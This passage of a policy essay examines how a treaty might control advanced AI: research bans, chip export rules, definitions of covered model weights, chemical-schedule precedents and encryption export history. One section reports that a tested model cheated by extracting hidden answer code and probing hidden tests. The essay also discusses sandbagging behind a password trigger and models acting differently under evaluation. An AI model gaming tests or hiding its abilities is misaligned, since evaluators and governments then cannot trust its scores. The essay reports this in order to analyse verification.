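The most obvious objection is that restricting research would harm science. Scher and colleagues concede that it is "normally a bad idea". They hope for negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the ban must be somewhat broad within it. The damage outside AI seems unlikely to be negligible, because their draft would restrict advances in making AI chips, and they note elsewhere that some of the same processes produce chips for smartphones. A ban on better processes would hold back both.

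They also point out that scientists have accepted limits before. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference in California agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA research, which ruled out certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The precedent suggests that scientists can be willing to accept limits, but it is less helpful for defining them. The Asilomar guidelines ruled out particular experiments, while Article VIII would restrict much of what AI researchers are trying to do, which is to make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train.

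Scher and colleagues respond to the vagueness objection by saying that an office can settle hard cases day by day, as US officials do for nuclear weapons data. That would work better if the office could explain its decisions, but a full explanation would raise the disclosure problem again. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the system for enforcing a research ban, including to carry out political repression or suppress legitimate research.

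In the United States, the ban would also face constitutional limits on restricting speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that classifying AI research may lead to prior restraint (blocking publication in advance), which courts would uphold only with hard evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. That evidence would be difficult to produce for a training method, because any harm would come later, through a model that someone else builds. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear secrecy law as a precedent but acknowledge that its constitutionality is unresolved.

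Another objection is that a handful of people could continue the research in private. Proponents think the field's small size helps their case. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom they think only hundreds are critical, so governments could keep track of many of them. However, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a new idea might come from any of them. Scher expects that making the research a crime would reduce the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. That would slow steady improvement, which depends on many people, more reliably than it would prevent a single unexpected discovery.

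The reply also weakens as AI systems take over more of the research. A state can interview 5,000 engineers, but copies of a capable model can work undetected on hidden chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that the rules governing models' behavior forbid them from speeding up AI research, but users of an open-weight model could remove that restriction through further training.

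Safety research is the hardest case because it often overlaps with work the draft restricts. Training a model to stop cheating on programming tests, for instance, also makes it a better programmer. A safety team doing that could need approval, and under the draft's limits it could not train a new frontier model without special permission. Scher and colleagues answer that a halt exists to give safety researchers time, and that relying on AI systems to do the safety work quickly would be an irresponsible gamble. But they also expect the most difficult safety problems to appear only in more advanced systems, so researchers would spend the extra years on models in which many of those problems had not yet appeared.

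## The case for controlling chips instead of information

The research ban in MIRI's draft treaty exists mainly to protect a limit on computing power. Others would list only advanced chips, leaving out weights, training recipes and ideas, because nobody can train or run a large model without chips, and states already know how to control physical goods.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares computing power with the other ingredients of AI and finds it the easiest to govern. Later supporters of chip controls have built on this argument.

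### Why chips suit a list

Large amounts of computing power are hard to hide because they need large data centres. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. The owner of a chip can also stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users can't use the same computing power at once, whereas a copied model works as well for the thief as for the developer.

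Inspectors can count chips and measure how fast they run, and few companies make them. According to a 2024 account, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC relied on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

The yearly accounts that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for sarin would also work for chips. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, buys 4,000, sells 1,000 and scraps 500. It should then hold 12,500. If inspectors count 11,500, the operator has to explain what happened to the missing 1,000.

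Sastry and colleagues rated trained models low for how easily outsiders can detect and quantify them, medium for how easily a holder can withhold them, and high for concentration among a few suppliers. The case for listing weights depends on the medium and high ratings. They rated algorithms low for both detection and withholding.

Sastry and colleagues advised governments not to regulate small amounts of computing, partly to protect privacy, and expected that some small-scale dangers would need other measures. A treaty that listed only hardware would rely on hardware controls more than they proposed.

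### How US policy returned to hardware

The older licence requirements for chips stayed when the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the January 2025 rule on chips and weights. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned at the same time that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese customers could be a sign of a forbidden weapons or military-intelligence use.

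Policy on direct sales then loosened. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, ended the presumption of denial for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Officials now judge each application separately. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, and the applicant must name any remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, a limit that no laboratory could verify for copies of a file.

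Renting chips abroad was the larger gap in the controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of chip importers after the US tightened controls on China. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a January 2025 discussion, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it served Chinese companies.

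BIS responded in November 2026 with the rule that also removed the entry for weights. BIS (2026) said it aimed to bring remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that America's best AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Neither statement mentions weights. The rule shows that Washington was willing to enforce controls on chips rather than weights, but it is weak evidence that officials had compared the two and found a weights entry useless.

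### Twelve million units of computing power

The November rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which BIS already used to rate single chips. To find a chip's TPP, take the number of multiply-and-add steps it can do each second, in trillions, double it, and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers:

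2 × 495 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter, less precise numbers. BIS adds up the scores of the chips in a group.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The 2025 rule had let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, an amount that the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. By the same conversion, the new threshold is:

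12 million ÷ 26.9 million × 1,700 ≈ 760 chips

The National Law Review calculates from the H100's exact score that 758 of the chips, or 95 servers of eight chips each, would exceed the threshold. Five racks of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also exceed it.

Much of the rule is meant to prevent evasion. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work between them. A subsidiary in Ireland counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an operator that takes on such a customer after its chips arrive also needs a licence. Operators already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get one. If a data centre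 won't share its checks on customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

The rule exempts computing for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, but it covers some other uses of models. According to Legal 500, it counts computing power given to a customer outside China who trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A Singaporean firm that runs an open-weight model for a large Chinese retailer could therefore push its data centre over the threshold, even though the retailer never receives any weights and no weights are on the list.

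The rule does not cover American data centres, because a chip installed in Virginia has not been exported. A treaty would have to count those chips too. In January 2025 most of the large AI systems were in the United States, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, said in the ChinaTalk discussion. Washington has so far used chip controls to limit other countries' computing power, but under a treaty it would have to declare its own.

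### What a copied model needs

Supporters of a hardware list argue that it also limits the use of stolen or published weights, because a model does nothing without chips. How far this is true depends on how many people want to use the model. Take the trillion-parameter model from earlier, which fills one terabyte. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory:

10¹² ÷ (141 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.1

Eight chips, the usual number in one server, are therefore enough. They leave about 128 gigabytes for the text the model is working on, enough for a small group of users. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 at the price Scher and colleagues gave, and H200s cost somewhat more. The server draws around 10 kilowatts, about as much as a few electric ovens, so inspectors would not find it by its electricity use.

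Serving the public takes far more hardware. Suppose the server writes 1,000 tokens a second in total, and ten million customers each want 10,000 tokens a day. The customers need 10¹¹ tokens and one server writes about 86 million:

10¹¹ ÷ (8.6 × 10⁷) ≈ 1,160 servers

That is about 9,300 chips, even if customers spread their requests evenly over the day.

Training a successor with 10²⁶ operations takes even more chips. An H200 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so one server would need about 400 years, and the 758 chips at the November threshold would need over four years. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 13,000 chips running at full speed, and more in practice because real training runs don't reach full speed. Better methods will reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability.

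| Hardware | What the holder can do | Harm it allows | Would chip controls catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips | Run one copy for a small group | Help with a pathogen; finding flaws in a hospital's software | Almost certainly not |
| About 760 chips | Run about 95 copies | Hacking or fraud against many targets at once | Perhaps, if cloud companies check customers |
| About 9,300 chips | Serve ten million people | Surveillance or propaganda on a national scale | Probably |
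| 13,000 chips or more | Train a new model in about 90 days | Abilities that no existing model has | Very probably |

Chip controls work well against the training of more dangerous models and against harms that need many copies of a model, but they do little about harms that need only a few good answers. For example, Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that if a model designs a new pathogen, people can easily share the design, so the damage doesn't depend on how widely anyone runs the model.

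TPP is also a poor guide to how many copies of a model someone can run, because it measures speed and the limit is memory. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but only 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs 13 H100s. A customer just under the threshold could hold 58 copies on H100s or 94 on H200s. A treaty meant to limit the use of copied weights would have to count memory as well as TPP.

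### Existing stocks, smuggling and small groups

Those who would list weights reply that it is too late for a chip treaty to start from an accurate count. Companies have already sold millions of advanced chips, and each state would have to account for its share in its opening declaration. If a country with a million chips failed to declare 1 per cent of them, the 10,000 missing chips would be too few to train a 10²⁶-operation model in 90 days, but they could run 1,250 copies of a trillion-parameter model. A treaty could therefore tolerate this error if it only limited training, but not if it also had to limit the use of stolen weights.

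Sales records would help inspectors find the gap, since so few companies supply the chips. Old chips also matter less for training as faster ones appear (a B200 scores 36,000 TPP, more than twice as much as an H100), but they can still run a copied model as well as before. Sales records are less useful for chips that China designs and makes itself, because a treaty body would need access to Chinese factories as well as to the accounts of Nvidia and TSMC.

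Putting chips on a control list doesn't by itself determine how many a government will let its rivals buy, and legal exports add to China's stock of chips. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, the January 2026 policy would let BIS license up to half a million for China. Half a million H200s have about 660 times the computing power that triggers the November rule.

Smuggling is the other common objection to chip controls. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) supported the 2025 rule partly as a way to curb chip smuggling. The November rule requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on to China. Recipients with American parent companies are exempt, but their suppliers must report to BIS every month.

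Smuggling undermines a limit on the use of weights more than a limit on training. Training a large model with smuggled chips takes thousands of them, gathered in one place with enough power, while running a stolen model takes a single server that fits in a van. But chip controls fail gradually. A treaty could survive the loss of 1 per cent of the world's chips, whereas a single leak defeats a duty to keep a model secret, because the thief can copy the file as many times as he likes. That difference is probably the best argument for putting hardware first.

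The case for controlling chips doesn't show that weights should stay off the list. Sastry and colleagues accept that compression, distillation and cheap further training make controls on computing less effective for small deployments, especially when the weights are easy to get. Guarding a closed model's weights is the only measure that would keep a small criminal group from using the model without the developer's supervision. Once the weights are published, they can no longer be guarded, and a limit on chips stops only the users who need many chips.

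## Can a list entry define the covered weights and stay current?

Guarding closed weights would deal with the small users whom chip controls miss, but only if a treaty can define which weights it covers. This is easy for chips, because their ratings are fixed. An H100 is rated at about 15,800 TPP whoever owns it, and will be in ten years. A model has no such rating. A treaty could define the covered models by the number of operations used to train them or by their test results. Supporters and critics of a weights list first disagree about whether either definition would work, and for how long.

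### Counting operations

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives practical reasons why so many rules rely on the number of training operations. Methods for counting them exist, developers can estimate the number before they build a model, and the companies that run the data centres may be able to confirm it. A developer could tell its government in March that a run starting in April will take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the government could declare the model before its weights exist. Tests can't give that warning because there is no model to test yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours counting partly for this reason and partly because no set of tests can cover every risk.

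A count of operations measures the computing used to train a model, but the treaty's members care about what the model can do. The California report notes that models for text, images and other kinds of data use vastly different amounts of computing, and advises against using the count alone.

Developers can also make a model more capable after training. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), they can let it reason for longer or try many times, or connect it to tools and a memory. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in a model that does this extra work on each question. Such a model would be a hundredfold below the American and Chinese figures, and well below the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Running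 it takes more chips for each answer, so chip controls would cover some of what a threshold based on training operations misses.

*The Closing Window* (2026) states two conditions for a training threshold to work. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips, and every model that a developer can train below the threshold must be harmless. The threshold could fail the first condition if developers learn to split a training run across many small sites. It fails the second once a developer can train a dangerous model with fewer operations than the list specifies.

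### One model, three scores

A test of what a model can do avoids many of these problems. A model that can guide someone through making a virus is dangerous whether its training took 10²⁴ operations or 10²⁶, and a more efficient training method doesn't make the test obsolete. But testers may disagree on the result.

In June 2026 METR (2026), a US non-profit that tests advanced models, got three very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also built exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's hidden tests would check.

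Suppose that a treaty covered every model with a time horizon above 50 hours. METR's result would depend on how it scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval | Above 50 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Probably, but the interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years |
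| Success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR's tasks measure reliably | Yes |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. The standard method would also give a perverse result in a treaty, because cheating lowers a model's score and makes the model more likely to stay off the list. Yet one form of cheating, finding a way into hidden files, is close to the hacking ability that a treaty might want to limit.

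METR still used the long-term trend and other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Experts can therefore sometimes place a model in a broad band even when its exact score is useless. Rival governments would accept that placement only if they trusted the experts.

METR's position shows how hard that trust would be to earn. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also depended on OpenAI for access, including to a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual safeguards. An international inspectorate would need the same access to Chinese models as to American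 ones.

Developers usually want high scores on commercial tests, but a company trying to stay off a treaty list would want low ones. It could give the testers a poor setup, or train the model to answer questions about viruses badly until someone types a password. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, so a later model might behave differently during a test without any instruction from its developer. Publishing the questions would make evasion easier, but keeping them secret would require each government to trust questions written by the other.

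Comparisons made since June also vary with the tester. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* says that whether Chinese models have caught up depends on who measures them. The top-ten test in China's draft list relies on a ranking, which never goes out of date, but whoever runs it would therefore decide what the list covers. A model would also come off the list once ten better ones appeared, even though it would be as dangerous as before.

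### An entry that uses both

Ansari concludes that a training threshold is a useful first filter but can't work alone. A treaty could follow that advice by using the count to decide which models to test, and the tests to decide which duties apply. With the tiers from the illustrative entry above, the definition might read:

*The weights of any general-purpose model trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, unless agreed tests place it below Tier 3; and the weights of any other model that agreed tests place in Tier 3 or above.*

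Under the "unless" wording, the developer has to show that its model is weak. If the result is as uncertain as METR's, the model stays on the list, so a company gains nothing from an inconclusive test. The company would still gain from a falsely low score that looked convincing, so inspectors would have to control the testing conditions.

The part of the entry after the semicolon is weaker because it covers a small but dangerous model only after someone tests it, and no one has a duty to test models below 10²⁵ operations. Lowering that threshold would catch more of these models, but it would also bring in more developers, many of them universities and small companies that don't plan to build anything dangerous.

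Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might verify that a model stayed under a set number of operations, or under a set score on a risk test, without showing that the rule addresses the danger. Someone would still have to establish separately that a virology score of, say, 60 per cent marks the point at which a model helps a real attacker.

### Fine-tuned, compressed, merged and distilled models

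Most models are derived models, made from other models, so a definition has to say when a new one inherits the duties of its parent. The 2025 US rule allowed limited further training of published weights. Its 25 per cent limit, which mattered only for large models, appears to refer to all the training, including what the second developer adds. If the published base took B operations and the second developer adds A, the limit is:

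A ≤ 0.25 × (B + A), so A ≤ B ÷ 3

A company could add up to 10²⁶ operations to a base model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ and still need no licence. If it added 2 × 10²⁵, it would be well under that limit, although the finished model would have taken 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, more than three times the entry's threshold.

The US margin would have allowed more than 30 times the computing that fine-tuning typically needs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used in the original training, which here means under 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A margin that generous made sense for BIS, which wanted businesses to adapt open models freely. It makes less sense in a treaty about pathogens, because a small amount of training on virology data could add more danger than a large amount on general text.

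Another problem with the rule was that its 10 per cent cut-off for training on another model's outputs could separate models of nearly equal ability. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and uses text from a secret 3 × 10²⁶ model for 9 per cent of that work. The count is 5 × 10²⁵ and the model needs no licence. If the share is 11 per cent, the count jumps above 3.5 × 10²⁶ and the model needs one. The rule also left out generated text that someone had published, so a developer could have avoided the higher count by posting the text online before training on it.

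A company that distils a rival's closed model through its public interface can't work out the operation count, because only the rival knows how many operations that model's training took. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes more generally how distillation separates what a model can do from the original training run.

Training operations are even harder to count for a merged model, which a developer makes by combining the weights of existing models, for example by averaging them. Suppose a developer merges two closed models of the same design, each trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The merged model's count is 1.2 × 10²⁶ if the developer adds the operations used to train both, 6 × 10²⁵ if it includes only one model's training, and almost nothing if it includes only the merge itself. The notes to entry 4E091 do not mention merging, so a company could have argued for whichever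 count kept its model off the list.

A treaty that copied the US method would miss several kinds of derived model:

| Derived model | By counting operations | By testing |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy of a listed model | Caught, because the training history is the same | Usually caught, unless compression has damaged the model |
| Published 3 × 10²⁶ model with 2 × 10²⁵ of private training | Missed | Caught if someone tests it |
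| Merger of two models below the threshold | Unclear | Caught if someone tests it |
| Small model with 9 per cent of its training on a listed model's outputs | Missed | Caught if someone tests it |
| Unlisted model with better tools or more computing for each answer | Missed | Caught only if the testers use similar tools and computing |

Descent would be a simpler basis for a rule. Any model that contains weights from a listed model, even in altered form, would be on the list until tests showed that it was harmless. This would work well for compressed, fine-tuned and merged models. For distilled models, the treaty would still need to set a minimum share of training data that came from a listed model, because the public internet contains a lot of text from the leading models and almost every new model learns from some of it. The rule would also need an exception for models descended from published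 ones, or every university with a modified copy would be in breach.

### How quickly 10²⁶ goes out of date

At the threefold yearly decline that Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take far fewer in two years:

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

A developer could then train an equally capable model with about a ninth of the computing and stay far below the entry's threshold. BIS noted in 2025 that leading developers were increasing the scale of their training severalfold each year. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore misses models with the abilities that worried its drafters, and it also covers models beyond the few most advanced.

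The obvious remedy is to write the decline into the entry. Lowering the threshold for every model would be unfair, because a model trained in 2026 would join the list in 2028 without having changed. The entry could instead adjust each model's count by the date of its training:

adjusted count = operations × 3ᵗ

Here t is the number of years between the treaty's start and the training run. The entry does not cover a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations at the start, because its count is not adjusted upward. A model trained with the same number of operations two years later has an adjusted count of 1.8 × 10²⁶, so the entry covers it.

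The formula depends on the rate, and errors in the rate compound. The table shows the operations needed later for an ability that takes 10²⁶ today:

| Time since the treaty's start | Falls twofold a year | Falls threefold a year | Falls fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 years | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²² |

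The highest and lowest figures differ about sixfold after two years, which could be acceptable in a treaty, but almost a hundredfold after five. An automatic formula could therefore keep the entry current between reviews, but people would still have to review the formula every year or two.

### How long the chemical schedules took to change

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. Novichoks were not on any schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Analysts at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described two rival proposals to add chemicals to Schedule 1, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia.

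Russia at first objected to the three countries' proposal. It changed its position after the other states accepted its own proposal to add different chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. On 27 November 2019 the members approved adding five families of compounds to the list, which Chemistry World reported as the first additions since the treaty came into force in 1997. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, the date OPCW (2019) had given its members.

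The decision came 20 months after the attack and took effect 27 months after it. If the computing needed for a fixed ability fell threefold a year, it would fall about twelvefold in 27 months. Even an uncontested change to the chemical schedules can take almost a year. The OPCW's Executive Council has up to 90 days to make a recommendation, members then have 90 days to object, and the change takes effect 180 days after the OPCW announces its approval.

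National governments may need longer to bring changes into force. Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes came into force for Canada, eight months after the OPCW's date. The OPCW issued *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) in January 2020 to explain what members would have to declare.

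UNIDIR's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the change an important sign of cooperation at a time when states were being openly accused of breaking the treaty. Russia and the United States agreed on a list of poisons less than two years after an attack that Britain blamed on Russia, so rivals can update a technical list even when relations are bad. But Russia got its own additions in return. If the United States proposed an entry that mainly covered Chinese models, China would probably ask for one that covered American models.

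Slow updates to the chemical treaty's schedules were also less of a problem, because the treaty's general ban made the Salisbury attack illegal even though no schedule listed the agent. A schedule of weights would have no general ban behind it, so no duties would apply to a model outside the definition until the members changed the list.

### Who could change the entry faster

Other lists have changed far more quickly, mostly because one government controlled them:

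| Change | Who decided | How soon it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Novichoks on Schedule 1 | The 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention | 27 months after the attack |
| Entry 4E091 | BIS | At once, though exporters had four months before they had to comply |
| Licence requirement for Mythos and Fable | The US commerce secretary | At once |
| Limits on research in MIRI's draft treaty | The head of the treaty body, in urgent cases | At once, but lapsing after 30 days without the Executive Council's approval |

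The June 2026 letter was fast partly because it named the models without defining anything. A treaty could also name models, as Schedule 1 names sarin. This would avoid disputes about operations or scores, but each new model would need its own entry, and developers release new models every few months. Mondaq notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. Treaty members would be unlikely to accept a list they weren't allowed to read.

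MIRI's arrangement suits a treaty better, because a technical body can act at once and governments can overrule it. The EU's AI Act does something similar domestically by letting the European Commission change the 10²⁵ figure as technology advances, without a new law. The Commission doesn't include rival powers, however, and a body with American and Chinese members could deadlock.

What happens during a deadlock would then matter more than the voting rule. If the old threshold stays in force until both sides agree to change it, the government that prefers a weaker list only has to refuse. If the threshold instead keeps falling by the agreed formula until both sides agree to stop it, that government has to persuade the other. The second design is more likely to keep the list current, but a government that fears the list will end up covering ordinary software is less likely to accept it. Negotiators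 could limit that fear by capping the total automatic change, for instance at fivefold, and requiring a vote for any further change.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Governments could find out whether a workable definition exists before they negotiate a treaty. One study could run the same virology and hacking tests on several dozen models whose developers disclose how many operations they used in training, and see how many models below the threshold reach a dangerous tier. If none did, either then or when researchers repeated the study with new models a year later, a count of operations would be good enough for a treaty with regular reviews. If small distilled models kept reaching the dangerous tier, the count would not work even as a first filter.

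Another study would send the same ten models to American, British and Chinese testers, who would work separately and place each model in a tier. Tiers are broad, so the testers could agree on a model's tier even if their exact scores differed. Frequent disagreement about tiers would be much more serious than the spread in METR's three numbers, which came from one identifiable problem that better-protected tests might fix.

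The evidence so far supports a modest entry. Counting operations and then testing could probably identify the closed models of the five or ten largest developers for a year or two at a time, and supporters of a list most want to guard the weights of those models. This method would be much worse at identifying small models derived from them, and no choice of threshold seems likely to fix that.

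## What export controls on software and technical information have achieved

Even a well-drafted entry for closed weights would achieve little if their holders could send them abroad unnoticed. Governments have controlled exports of software and technical information since the Cold War. They have listed encryption programs, hacking tools, one kind of image-analysis software and, in China, recommendation algorithms. These controls often changed what large companies did, but it is much harder to find cases of them stopping someone determined to evade them.

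### Forty-two states and no inspectors

The Wassenaar Arrangement maintains lists of arms and dual-use goods that many governments copy into their own law. It replaced CoCom, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies kept technology from the Soviet bloc. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Wassenaar Arrangement*, negotiations on a successor began in November 1993 and produced an agreement in December 1995. Russia, one of CoCom's main targets, joined the new body.

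The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 participating states, including Russia, Ukraine, India and the United States, but not China or Israel. The members change the lists by consensus, so a single objection can block a new entry.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text makes each member state solely responsible for approving or refusing transfers under its own law. Members notify each other of refusals and of certain transfers to non-members. If Germany refuses to license a laser for a buyer in the Gulf, the other members may learn of it, but Italy can still license the sale of a similar one.

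The Wassenaar Arrangement has a small secretariat in Vienna and no inspectors. It is not a treaty, so an entry on its control lists binds companies only once a government writes it into national law. The European Union's dual-use regulation adopts the Wassenaar standards, adds to them and applies directly in every member state (SIPRI 2026).

### What the lists leave out

Two notes at the front of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) apply to all the dual-use entries. The General Technology Note contains the same "required" test as the US rule, and keeps such technology under control even if someone could also apply it to an unlisted item. The General Software Note describes software that the lists do not control. Each note has its own exemptions:

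| Exemption | Technology | Software | What it might free in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the public domain | Yes | Yes | Downloadable weights, published papers |
| Basic scientific research | Yes | No | A university's theory of why large networks learn |
| Sold at retail to anyone, for users to install themselves | No | Yes, except encryption, which has its own test | A model sold as an ordinary download, if weights count as software |
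| Minimum information for a patent application | Yes | No | A training method described in a patent filing |
| Minimum needed to install, run or repair an item cleared for export | Yes | Yes, in machine-readable form | Instructions for running an exported system |

An item is in the public domain if its owner has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright doesn't count as a restriction, so most open-weight models would be exempt. The exemption is less certain under some licences, such as Meta's for its Llama models, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

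The retail exemption covers software but not technology, so the classification of weights matters. BIS classified them as technology. A government that classified them as software might have to exempt any model sold to the general public as a download that buyers could install without much help. The developer could then charge $50 a copy, keep the code and training recipe secret, and export the model freely. Drafters could close this gap by excluding weights from the exemption, as they did with encryption.

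### Controlling a conversation

Customs officers can't stop an email at the border, so members of export control regimes have also agreed how to handle intangible transfers. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006) recommends that national laws define which transfers by speech or electronic means count as exports, and when the export takes place. It also recommends that licence holders record what technology they transferred, when, and to whom, and that authorities regularly check compliance, monitor organisations they suspect of unlicensed transfers, and punish breaches. The Nuclear Suppliers Group endorsed a similar paper in July 2025, according to its *Good Practices* page.

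Suppose a Dutch firm has a licence to teach a Brazilian customer how to make a controlled ceramic. Its log would show the customer's name, the design files it emailed and the week its engineer spent at the customer's factory. An inspector could compare the log with the firm's emails and travel bookings. If the engineer later explained the process to a friend over dinner, these records would not show it.

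The guidance began as a US proposal. While work on it was under way, a Council of the EU paper (2005) reported that reviews of EU member states had found difficulties in applying the EU's own rule on intangible transfers. The 2006 text left members to write the definitions themselves. It sensibly describes what a cooperative exporter should do, but it contains no evidence of how many transfers the controls catch.

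### Encryption, from munition to shop software

Encryption is the longest-running test of export controls on software. An encryption program scrambles a message with a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States kept most encryption software on its Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles. Companies could generally export mass-market products only if they used short keys, usually 40 bits long.

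A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. At a million guesses a second, trying them all takes:

2⁴⁰ ÷ 10⁶ ≈ 1.1 million seconds, or about 13 days

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered 128-bit encryption to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used idle computers at French research institutions to break a message encrypted with the export version in eight days. At the same speed, breaking a 128-bit key would take about 10²⁵ years.

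The control did little to stop people from getting strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. The rules did not restrict printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

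The United States relaxed its encryption controls in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In December 1998 Wassenaar's members stopped controlling products with keys of up to 56 bits and raised the limit for mass-market products to 64 bits, then removed the mass-market limit two years later. In January 2000 the United States allowed companies to export retail products of any key length after a technical review, and let people post source code publicly if they notified the government.

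The Wassenaar list still covers encryption, but its Cryptography Note exempts products that anyone can buy in a shop or online and install themselves, provided that users can't easily change the encryption. The control now applies mainly to specialised products with identifiable buyers.

For about a decade, the export control weakened the encryption in ordinary products, which was useful to intelligence services that wanted to read ordinary traffic. The harm to security outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the short keys of the export era, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

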